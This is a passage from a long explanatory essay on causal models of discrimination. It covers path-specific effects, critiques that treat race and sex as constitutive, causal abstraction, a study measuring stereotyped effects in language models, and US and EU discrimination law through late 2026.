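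Labelling a path fair therefore doesn't settle whether the cutoff may change the effect along it. They propose two standards. Under "weak business necessity", a decision may pass on the existing effect along the path, but the cutoff may not change it. "Strong business necessity" also allows the cutoff to change the effect. For example, the weak standard could permit a fitness requirement for construction work but not a cutoff that turns a small difference in fitness between men and women into the exclusion of nearly all women.

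Neither view of discrimination handles the cutoff easily. The cutoff treats equal scores equally, so it is not obviously a biased mechanism. If we mark the arrow from score to decision, using a reference point gives every applicant the same decision. If we mark the arrow from sex to score, the company hires everyone when we feed in "man" and no one when we feed in "woman".

More practical remedies are to move the cutoff or to replace it with random selection. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) describes an image-recognition system that exaggerated links between gender and objects in its training pictures. After its cutoff was changed so that it identified men in the right share of images, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Ashurst and colleagues mention hiring each applicant at random with the predicted probability, which would keep the company's gap at two points but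 leave each decision to chance.

Plečko and Bareinboim also used records from a Boston intensive care unit to study a rule that keeps the half of patients with the highest predicted risk under the closest care. Being black lowered a patient's chance of this care along the direct path, and the cutoff added to this effect. The indirect and spurious effects were in the opposite direction.

In the COMPAS data, they found a statistically significant direct effect of race on the COMPAS score but not on actual reoffending. Rho and colleagues used a different causal graph and found no path from race to the score, so the two studies disagree about where the score's racial gap comes from.

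### When a language model replaces the whole process

An ordinary predictor replaces only the equation for the outcome and takes everything else from real people's records. A language model asked to describe a person can also make up their education and income. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) therefore replaces the real mechanisms with the model's in three stages: first the outcome, then the mediators, and finally the protected attribute and the confounders. Measuring the direct, indirect and spurious effects after each stage shows which path a change follows and which mechanism it comes from.

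Plečko tested ten open-weight models against three US surveys, using 8,192 records from each survey. In one test, the models received the race, sex and age of real respondents and wrote short stories that mentioned each person's education and income, and whether they smoked marijuana every month. A second language model then extracted these details from the stories.

In the survey data, the direct effect of belonging to a racial minority lowered the probability of monthly marijuana use by 3.8 percentage points. When Google's Gemma 3 27B supplied the outcome and the mediators, the direct effect raised it by 4.3 points, so the model had added a stereotype that the real data contradict.

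Across all the tests, Plečko looked at effects that disadvantage minorities or women in the real world. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of these effects became larger and 7% to 44% changed direction. A change of direction can also be harmful. Along the direct path, minority respondents' risk of diabetes was 5.7 points higher in reality but 1.8 points lower in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B. A clinic that relied on such a model could overlook patients who need screening.

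The share of the change attributed to each stage also depends on the order of the stages, as it did with the two reforms of the biased employer. Plečko replaces the outcome first because the reverse order would require learning the real mechanisms from limited data and then applying them to people generated by the model. If the model's mechanisms for education and income interact with its mechanism for the outcome, a different order could give each mechanism a different share.

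## Can race or sex be separated from the mechanisms it acts through?

When Plečko replaced a language model's mechanisms with real ones, Plečko had to assume that race stayed the same thing throughout. The path criterion depends on the same assumption, because it changes a person's race on some paths and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption is a mistake. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), they argue that many of the things a causal graph shows as effects of sex are part of what sex is.

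### Causes and constituents

A cause is separate from its effect and comes before it. August falls in summer in the northern hemisphere because of what the two words mean, not because August causes summer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such relations constitutive, and their main example is religion. Suppose a model has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection of Christ. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and still be a Catholic. But if we change the model so that all Catholics go to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, modularity requires "Catholic" to keep its meaning and its other effects. That is implausible if Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is.

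They say the same about sex at Berkeley. In the usual graph, we can remove the arrow from sex to department and leave the arrow from sex to admission unchanged. But on their view, the expectation that men do mathematics and women don't is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. If both sexes applied to every department equally, sex would be a different social category, and we wouldn't know how committees would respond to it.

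Their argument for this view starts from what makes discrimination wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but this is not like rejecting women, because nothing else in life depends on earlobes. If schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to resemble sex discrimination. So the direct effect of sex matters morally because of the same patterns that the graph represents as separate, indirect effects.

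Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. On this view, a counterfactual test alone cannot detect discrimination. We also need an account of the practices that make up the category, and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly given those practices.

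The objection is strongest against counterfactuals about a whole society. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) questions whether race would affect police killings in the same way if black and white people were equally wealthy, and nobody knows that it would. The same doubt applies to Jackson and VanderWeele's estimate of the wage gap that would remain if black men had white men's test scores.

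This argument is weaker against counterfactuals about one applicant. If a committee had mistaken one woman for a man, mathematics would still be seen as a male subject and sex would still mean what it means now. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can imagine changing one person's features, but they doubt that we can use the comparison to determine whether the committee discriminated.

### One diploma, two comparisons

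An invented example shows how this doubt affects path-specific effects. Two colleges teach equally well. Most black students in the region go to Hill College, and most white students go to Lake College. An employer interviews their graduates at these rates:

| | Hill diploma | Lake diploma |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50% | 60% |
| White applicants | 50% | 70% |

The employer thinks less of Hill because it is a black college. When a white applicant has a Hill diploma, the employer wonders why she didn't get into Lake. The diploma counts against both applicants, but the employer interprets it differently in each case.

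Take a black Hill graduate who would have gone to Lake if she had been white. Her chance of an interview would have been 70% instead of 50%, so the total effect of race is 20 percentage points. How much of this is direct depends on how we describe the mediator:

- We could record which college she attended. Her white counterpart on the direct path then also has a Hill diploma and a 50% chance, so the direct effect is zero.
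- We could record whether she attended the college that people expected of her. Her white counterpart then went to Lake and has a 70% chance, so the direct effect is 20 points.

Both descriptions fit the same four interview rates. If we count only the direct path as unfair, the employer passes under the first description but fails under the second.

A defender of the path criterion can argue that it is better to describe applicants by the college they attended than by whether they attended the college people expected of them. An applicant's college can be named without mentioning her race, but the expected college is defined partly by her race, so the second variable is not modular. That is a good technical reason, but the employer responds to what a diploma means, and that depends on who holds it. The first description holds the words on the diploma fixed, while the second holds their meaning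 fixed. Choosing between them therefore means assuming that an employer owes equal treatment either to graduates of the same college or to people who took the usual route for someone like them.

An auditor who considers both paths unfair will find 20 points under either description. The choice of description matters when one path is fair and the other isn't, and those are the cases where people need path-specific effects.

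Adding a mediator can have a similar result. *Direct Effects* compares two graphs of race and wages. In the first, race affects wages only directly. The second adds a mediator, each worker's position in a labour market that sorts people by race. The graphs can represent the same causal facts, yet the direct effect is smaller in the second. This is a serious problem for anyone who equates discrimination with the direct effect, but less serious for the path criterion, because an auditor can label the new path unfair too.

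Even then, the size of the correction remains open. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) gives the example of Jamal, a black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly black school. His white counterpart might have the same average, or 3.9 after a correction for the racial gap within the school. Or he might attend a mostly white school nearby and have 3.82 after a correction for the national gap. The essay argues that causal facts can't determine which counterpart to use. This is too strong. Someone has to specify the complaint first, but if it is that Jamal's school treats black students worse, the relevant gap is the one within the school.

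The essay also suggests that path labels may add nothing to the moral judgements people already hold, because people keep the labels when the results match those judgements and change them when they don't. But people test most moral principles against particular cases in this way. A label chosen for one case can still give a surprising answer in the next, which gives people a reason to reconsider either the label or the answer.

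### Changing a signal of race

Weinberger replies that experiments can test for racial discrimination without changing anyone's race. For example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with either black-sounding or white-sounding names, and the names affected which résumés got callbacks. They chose the names using birth certificates and a survey. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among black people but which survey respondents did not identify as black names.

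The name matters only as a signal of race. An ordinary intervention would set the name regardless of its usual causes, so the name would carry no information about race. In a signal manipulation, the experimenter instead gives a black applicant the name the applicant would have had if white. If S is the signal and Y is the decision, the experimenter compares Y(S(black)) with Y(S(white)), while the applicant remains black and the qualifications stay fixed. Nested counterfactuals of this kind define indirect effects.

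Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see what happens to its price, but a dealer can list an original as a forgery. Society makes authenticity valuable, but being authentic is different from being listed as authentic. Similarly, race can be a social status without consisting of the signs people use to recognise it.

Some studies only need a setting where the signal of race or sex disappears. For example, Grogger and Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police can't see a driver's race in the dark.

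The method works less well when there are many signals. Academics restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with a woman as Donald Trump and a man as Hillary Clinton, both copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male Clinton than to the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Gender could still have made a difference, because people judge a smile differently in a man and in a woman. A fairer test might need the man to smile less, and then to change other parts of his manner, with no obvious place to stop. Weinberger concedes that claims about discrimination have no clear causal meaning when the list of signals is open-ended. The proposal also offers no way to separate race from class, and choosing which signals to hold fixed remains partly a moral decision.

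Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that even a name changes more than one thing. They cite studies in which black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about income and criminal records. In another study, people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was black.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to Gaebler and colleagues' study of prosecutors, which compared black and white suspects with the same case details. Suppose both suspects' files record an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn. A prosecutor may find that location unsurprising for the black suspect and odd for the white one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would therefore replace the shared case details in the formula, x, with "bx" for a black suspect and "wx" for a white one. They reject the usual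 description of this as an interaction between race and the case details, because it suggests that the details have a meaning before anyone connects them to a person.

This affects what we can conclude from Gaebler and colleagues' estimate, but it does not make the estimate wrong. Anything prosecutors associate with a suspect's race is part of how they respond to race, so the comparison includes it. Suppose prosecutors charged white suspects more often than black suspects with identical files. This is discrimination against white suspects if identical files deserve identical treatment, but it may not be if prosecutors should allow for police arresting black people more readily. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend the moral judgement behind such studies, though they do not say the studies are impossible.

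If researchers sent the employer test résumés with Hill diplomas, those with black names and those with white names would each get interviews 50% of the time, and the researchers would find no discrimination. If the résumés had Lake diplomas, they would find a gap of 10 points. Both results would be correct, but neither would compare the usual black applicant with the usual white applicant, whose chances differ by 20 points.

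### Two levels of description

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* raises another difficulty for Weinberger. A résumé study holds some details fixed, such as education and work history, and changes others, such as names. If all of these are merely signals of gender, little seems left for gender to consist of, which contradicts the social view of gender that Weinberger wanted to accommodate.

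The paper's own solution uses two causal models. Its example is a bird trained to peck at red objects. A detailed model has a variable for an object's exact shade, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise, and a simple model has a variable for its colour, red or blue. Shade and colour cannot go in the same model because nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade.

An "alignment", written τ, translates the detailed model into the simple one. Here it turns crimson and scarlet into red, and cyan and turquoise into blue. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if the alignment is "causally consistent", which means that for every intervention I:

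τ(result of I in the detailed model) = result of τ(I) in the simple model

We get the same answer whether we change the shade and translate the result, or translate the change and make it in the simple model. Changing crimson to cyan stops the pecking, and so does changing red to blue. If the bird pecked at scarlet but not at crimson, the condition would fail, because we could no longer predict whether the bird would peck at an object just by knowing it was red. A looser version allows the two answers to differ by less than some tolerance, ε.

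The paper treats gender like colour. The detailed model contains the details that make up gender, such as name, pronouns, dress and education, and the simple model contains gender itself. To change a person's gender, we change enough of these details that the alignment maps them to a different gender. Modularity only has to hold within each model, so gender can be a cause even if it consists of social facts.

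This is a good answer to the claim that causal models cannot represent socially constructed categories at all. But it does not guarantee that a category will be useful. Suppose the detailed model of our employer contains each applicant's name and college, and the alignment counts anyone with a black-sounding name as black. There are then four ways to change a black applicant into a white one:

| Change | Effect on chance of interview |
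|---|---|
| Black Hill graduate to white Hill graduate | 0 |
| Black Hill graduate to white Lake graduate | +20 points |
| Black Lake graduate to white Lake graduate | +10 points |
| Black Lake graduate to white Hill graduate | −10 points |

Exact consistency would require all four effects to be equal. If the simple model uses the midpoint for each race, 55% for black applicants and 60% for white applicants, it is wrong by up to 10 points, twice the difference between the races. The average of the four effects is 5 points and the largest is 20, so we also have to decide how to combine them. The paper points out that this decision is partly moral, and cites the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who criticised focusing on averages because they can hide what happens to black women.

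The paper also accepts that researchers must justify which groups they compare. For example, an experimenter might compare a man and a woman who both wear a skirt to a job interview. On this account, the experimenter can hold dress fixed even if it is part of gender, to compare a woman who follows gender norms with a man who does not. Whether that is the right comparison is a moral question, like the one that divided the US Supreme Court in the Bostock case.

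Whether a path-specific effect exists can depend on a theory of what race is, because a causal model that contains race cannot also contain, as separate variables, the things race consists of. If a person's college is only an effect of their race, the model can include the path race → college → interview. If the college is part of their race, that path disappears and the college's influence becomes part of the overall effect of race, so nobody can label it separately as fair or unfair.

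The doubt about society-wide counterfactuals also remains, because the alignment describes the categories as they are now. If men and women became equally likely to wear skirts, dress would no longer be part of what makes up gender, and researchers would need a new alignment.

### Does looking at mechanisms avoid the problem?

On the mechanism view, we don't have to imagine the black Hill graduate as white. The two colleges teach equally well, so the employer has no good reason to prefer one, and it could interview 70% of all graduates. We can conclude this without deciding whether college is part of race or which description of the diploma is right. We have to settle those questions only if we want to call the old rule racial discrimination.

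This advantage depends on knowing what a fair rule would be. When nobody knows, Tang and colleagues keep the biased rule but give it fixed values. If the employer enters "white" for everyone, black Lake graduates rise to 70%, but Hill graduates stay at 50%. If it also enters "Lake", everyone gets 70%. Choosing between these repairs means deciding whether the rule is wrong only in how it responds to race or also in how it responds to college, which again depends on what the diploma means.

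People can also disagree about which rule is fair. Someone might argue that a black graduate who overcame discrimination to get her diploma deserves more credit for it than a white graduate does. On that view, equal interview rates would be unfair, and data about the employer's decisions couldn't resolve the disagreement.

The mechanism view also needs modularity. Modularity is reasonable to assume when one firm changes its interview rule, since students are unlikely to choose a different college because of it. But if every employer stopped marking down Hill diplomas, more white students might go to Hill, and a Hill diploma would be a weaker sign of a person's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would welcome this, because they think the purpose of fighting discrimination is to change what social categories mean. However, we could not use the present equations to predict who would then apply from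 each college or how employers would interpret their diplomas.

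## Does discrimination law look for a path or for a practice?

Courts have to decide discrimination cases without first agreeing on what race or sex is. In the United States, most employment cases fall under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Judges apply it in two ways. In some cases they consider how the employer would have treated the same employee if she had been another race or sex, which is close to the path view. In others they consider whether one of the employer's practices, such as a test, excludes a group without good reason, which is closer to the mechanism view.

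### The same employee with a different race or sex

The ruling that guided Pearl's definition of the natural direct effect was the Seventh Circuit's *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996). The court described one question as central to any employment-discrimination case: would the employer "have taken the same action" if the employee's race, sex, age or religion had been different "and everything else had remained the same"? (Pearl's version has "been" where the court wrote "remained".)

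A white supervisor at a steel company dismissed Cathy Carson, who is also white, before her probation ended, and another white employee replaced her. The trial judge thought the replacement's race prevented her from making an initial case, but the appeals court disagreed and gave an example. Suppose an employer keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of the staff, but keeps white workers who rank in the top half. A black worker at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white worker with the same rank would keep, and the employer can't make up for this by hiring another black worker. The two views agree here, because the worker would keep his job either if he were white or if the employer used the white workers' cutoff for everyone.

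Carson lost anyway, because the company said it had dismissed her for being a mediocre employee who did not get on with her colleagues, and she had too little evidence that the real reason was race.

Her case has limited authority because the Seventh Circuit is one of 13 federal appeals courts, and its rulings bind only the federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The court has continued to use the question in more recent cases. But the question cannot be central in "any" employment-discrimination case, because disparate-impact claims do not depend on it, and the Supreme Court had accepted those claims 25 years earlier.

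The Supreme Court used a similar test in Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), a ruling that applies nationwide. Employers had dismissed two gay men and a transgender woman, and the Court had to decide whether this was discrimination because of sex. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six of the nine justices, explained that a but-for test means changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Under this test, sex need not be the only or main cause.

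Gorsuch imagined two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and are alike in every other relevant way. If the employer dismisses only the man, it has discriminated because of sex, since he would have kept his job if he had been a woman.

In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito added two more employees:

| Employee | Attracted to | Dismissed? |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Yes |
| Woman | Men | No |
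| Woman | Women | Yes |
| Man | Women | No |

Alito argued that the two dismissed employees have their sexual orientation in common, not their sex. If we change the gay man's sex but keep him gay, he becomes a woman attracted to women, and the employer still dismisses her.

The two descriptions of a college diploma raised the same difficulty. Sex has a direct effect on the dismissal if we hold "attracted to men" fixed, but not if we hold "attracted to one's own sex" fixed. Gorsuch's answer resembles the argument from modularity. He asked readers to imagine writing instructions for who should tick a box marked "homosexual" without using the words "man", "woman" or "sex", and said nobody could do it. That is a good reason to prefer his comparison, but it does not show that the employer thought about the matter this way.

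Both rulings hold the employee's other characteristics fixed, so they test for a direct effect. In the first hiring model, the direct effect includes the two points for men but not the lost year of experience.

### A practice without a good reason

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for many of its jobs. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate. As the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because neither requirement was "significantly related to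 successful job performance".

In causal terms, race affected schooling, schooling determined who had a diploma, and the diploma determined who could get the job. Duke Power did not run the segregated schools, but it imposed the diploma requirement, which was the last arrow in the path, and the Court faulted that requirement. The remedy also follows the mechanism view. Treating black men as white along the path would have made 34% of them eligible under the diploma rule, whereas dropping the rule removed the barrier for everyone, including the 66% of white men without a diploma.

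In Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), the Court made clear that a gap alone is not enough. The case concerned an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly non-white and whose other workers were mostly white. The Court required the workers to identify the specific practice that had caused this difference. Otherwise, it reasoned, employers might adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued.

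Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A case that reaches trial has three steps:

1. The employee identifies "a particular employment practice" and shows that it has a disparate impact on a group that Title VII protects.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

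The second step is the business-necessity defence. Causal fairness researchers borrowed the term for paths they consider legitimate, but under Title VII the defence justifies a practice, and only for a particular job.

Connecticut v. Teal (1982) shows how far this focus on a single practice can go. A state agency used a written test as the first stage in choosing supervisors, and 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The agency then promoted 23% of all the black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed black candidates who had failed the test to challenge it. Someone who looked only at the total effect of race on promotion would have seen no disadvantage to black candidates.

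But the practice must still harm a protected group more than others. In Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977), a woman challenged Alabama's rule that prison guards had to be at least 5′2″ (157 cm) tall and weigh at least 120 pounds (54 kg). Together, the limits excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. The state said it needed strong guards, but it had no evidence linking height and weight to the strength required, and the Court pointed out that the state could test strength directly. The case closely resembles the invented example of the employer who rewarded height. A man of 5′1″ faced the same unjustified rule but could not have brought the same claim, because the rule favoured men as a group, and nobody could have brought it if men and women had been equally tall.

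So Title VII lets people challenge one faulty step, as Tang and colleagues propose, but only if that step produces a disparity between protected groups. Title VII does not cover an arbitrary penalty that falls equally on every such group.

### When the claimant does not have the attribute

The EU Court of Justice has gone further in separating discrimination from the claimant's own attribute. In Coleman v. Attridge Law (2008), Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary in London, said her employer had treated her worse than colleagues whose children were not disabled, and that her managers had called her lazy when she asked for time off to care for her disabled son. Coleman was not disabled herself. The Court ruled that the EU's ban on direct disability discrimination in employment covered her if her employer had treated her worse because of her son's disability.

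Changing whether Coleman was disabled would make no difference to how her employer treated her, so we have to change her son's disability instead. The ordinary path test then works. Ancestral closure, which adds the causes of a protected attribute to the list, would not include her son's disability, because that disability does not cause any disability of hers. The case therefore extends the list of people whose attributes count, without replacing the path view.

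CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (2015) is harder to reconcile with that view. Anelia Nikolova, who was not Roma, ran a grocery shop in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The electricity company had put the district's meters on pylons six to seven metres above the ground, while meters elsewhere were at about 1.7 metres. Nikolova could not read her meter to check her bills. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections.

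A simple causal graph of the case is one chain with a side branch:

- Her ethnicity → district of her shop → share of Roma residents → company's policy → height of her meter
- District of her shop → recorded tampering → company's policy

The first arrow is there because ethnicity can influence where people live and work. The complaint is about the arrow from the share of Roma residents to the company's policy. Here is what different changes would do if the company put the meters out of reach because the residents were Roma:

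| What we change | Height of Nikolova's meter |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6–7 m |
| Her ethnicity, with her shop in the same place | 6–7 m |
| Her ethnicity and everything it influences | 6–7 m |
| The ethnic make-up of the district | About 1.7 m |
| The company's policy, so that it ignores ethnicity | About 1.7 m |

The third row rests on the assumption that Nikolova would have opened her shop in the same place if she had been Roma, which seems reasonable in a mainly Roma district. Her own ethnicity therefore has no effect on her meter along any path. The result might differ for a Roma neighbour, who might have lived in another district if she had not been Roma. An audit of all the company's customers could detect this effect and reveal discrimination against Roma people. But only the neighbour would then have a complaint, although her meter and Nikolova's hang on the same pylons.

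The Court ruled that Nikolova could rely on the EU's ban on ethnic discrimination even though she was not Roma. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company had acted for reasons related to ethnicity. It considered it relevant that the company had said Roma people did most of the tampering, and that the policy covered every customer in the district, whether or not anyone had tampered with their meter. If ethnicity was not the reason, the policy could still be indirect discrimination unless the company showed that it was necessary and proportionate.

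Like the university's budget cut, the policy is a response to the make-up of a group and harms everyone in the same place. The judgment fits the mechanism view better than the path view. The one large exception is that the company's reason had to concern a protected attribute, or its policy had to put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If the company had put the meters out of reach because it disliked the local football team, Nikolova would have had no claim of this kind.

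Such a case is harder to bring under Title VII, which prohibits discrimination because of "such individual's" race or other protected attribute. American courts have allowed a white employee to sue after an employer penalised him for having a black wife. They reasoned that the employer had objected to an interracial marriage, which it would not have been if the employee had been black. On this reasoning the path still starts at the employee's own race, but that wouldn't have helped Nikolova, because changing her ethnicity would not have lowered the meter.

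Since 2024, Britain's Equality Act has also allowed a person to claim indirect discrimination if a practice puts them at substantively the same disadvantage as a protected group they do not belong to. A short man, for example, could challenge a height requirement that disadvantages women, but his claim would still depend on the difference in height between men and women.

### Disparate impact in late 2026

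The US government has been withdrawing from disparate impact since April 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to eliminate the approach as far as possible. According to the order, as quoted in a Justice Department statement, disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination where groups have different outcomes. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules for programmes that receive federal money.

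On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, declared the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. The EEOC is the federal agency that enforces Title VII. Its 1978 guidelines tell employers how to show that a selection method with a disparate impact is related to the job.

The opinion's main objection is that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results.

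The opinion accepts that Title VII includes disparate impact but would make each step of a case harder for employees:

- A practice counts as a business necessity if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are presumed to be related to the job.
- The employee must show that the practice itself, and not "external factors or other employer practices", caused the disparity.
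- The employee must identify an alternative that works equally well, taking cost into account, and has less disparate impact.

On this reading, disparate impact is only a way to detect practices that are likely to involve intentional discrimination. The law is then closer to the path view, because an unjustified practice matters mainly as evidence that an employer responded to race when choosing it.

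The first change is difficult to reconcile with Griggs, which was about a high-school diploma requirement. The opinion's explanation is that Griggs involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain why the justices were suspicious, but they ruled on the basis that the company had no discriminatory intent.

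The second change is ambiguous. At Duke Power, the difference between 34% and 12% kept black men out only because the schools were unequal and the company required a diploma. Changing either would have closed this gap, so both were but-for causes. If employees had to show that no external factor contributed, they could challenge almost no educational requirement, because differences in education nearly always arise before people apply for a job. If they only had to show that the gap would shrink without the practice, Griggs would pass this step.

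Several agencies acted after the opinion appeared:

- On June 30, the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).
- OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the 1978 guidelines from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that hiring methods be related to the job.
- In August, the Federal Trade Commission also pared back its use of disparate impact, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*.
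- On October 28, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect.

The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the 1978 guidelines themselves. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the government's schedule projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

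None of this repeals the 1991 provisions. Employees can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, under Title VII or state law, as noted in the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The opinion also lacks the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), although the firm expects the opinion's arguments to appear in future cases.

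The Supreme Court may soon change the legal position again. The civil rights group PRRAC (2026) reports that the Court agreed on October 19 to hear a challenge to race-neutral school admissions policies in Montgomery County, Maryland. According to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*, the case concerns the role of disparate-impact evidence and could also affect employment law.

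### What this means for auditing algorithms

Employers that use software to screen applicants now have less reason to fear a federal investigation for disparate impact, but applicants can still sue. Bloomberg Government reports in *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. The NWLC, a women's rights group that opposes the change, argues in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that the possibility of disparate-impact claims made employers examine their selection criteria more carefully.

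The simplest audits compare selection rates between groups. A 2021 New York City law requires such audits every year for automated hiring tools. These comparisons can reveal a disparity, but an applicant who sues also needs to identify the practice that causes it. This is hard when software combines hundreds of inputs into one score. Under the 1991 law, a court can treat the whole process as a single practice if its elements can't be separated. But the employer may then be able to defend the software by showing that it predicts performance well overall, even if one input excludes many people without improving the prediction.

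Testing one mechanism at a time can produce useful evidence under either the traditional approach or the stricter one. Suppose a program selects 40% of white applicants and 25% of black applicants. When an auditor removes postcodes and retrains the program, it selects 37% and 33% and predicts job performance equally well. The auditor has identified a particular practice and found both evidence that it causes much of the disparity and an alternative that works as well. A path-specific audit could show that race affects selection through postcode, but the applicant would also need to show that the employer gains nothing by using postcodes.

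The law also restricts the remedy. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. Chiappa's correction, which can raise a woman's score to offset unfair paths, looks much like such an adjustment, although a court would first have to decide whether the program's score counts as a test. Dropping postcodes for everyone, or entering the same reference point for everyone as Tang and colleagues do, is much easier to defend.

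Even a uniform change may be unlawful, because in the Office of Legal Counsel's view, a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. An employer that removes postcodes because they do not predict performance has a reason unrelated to race. It would have no such reason if it tried many reference points and kept those that most benefit a racial group, as Tang and colleagues' last step could require.

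Applicants can rarely run these tests before they sue, because the employer or its supplier has the program and the data. Yet on the stricter reading, when they file they would have to identify the practice and give facts showing that it causes the disparity. If employers respond to the new policy by testing less, that evidence will be even harder to get.
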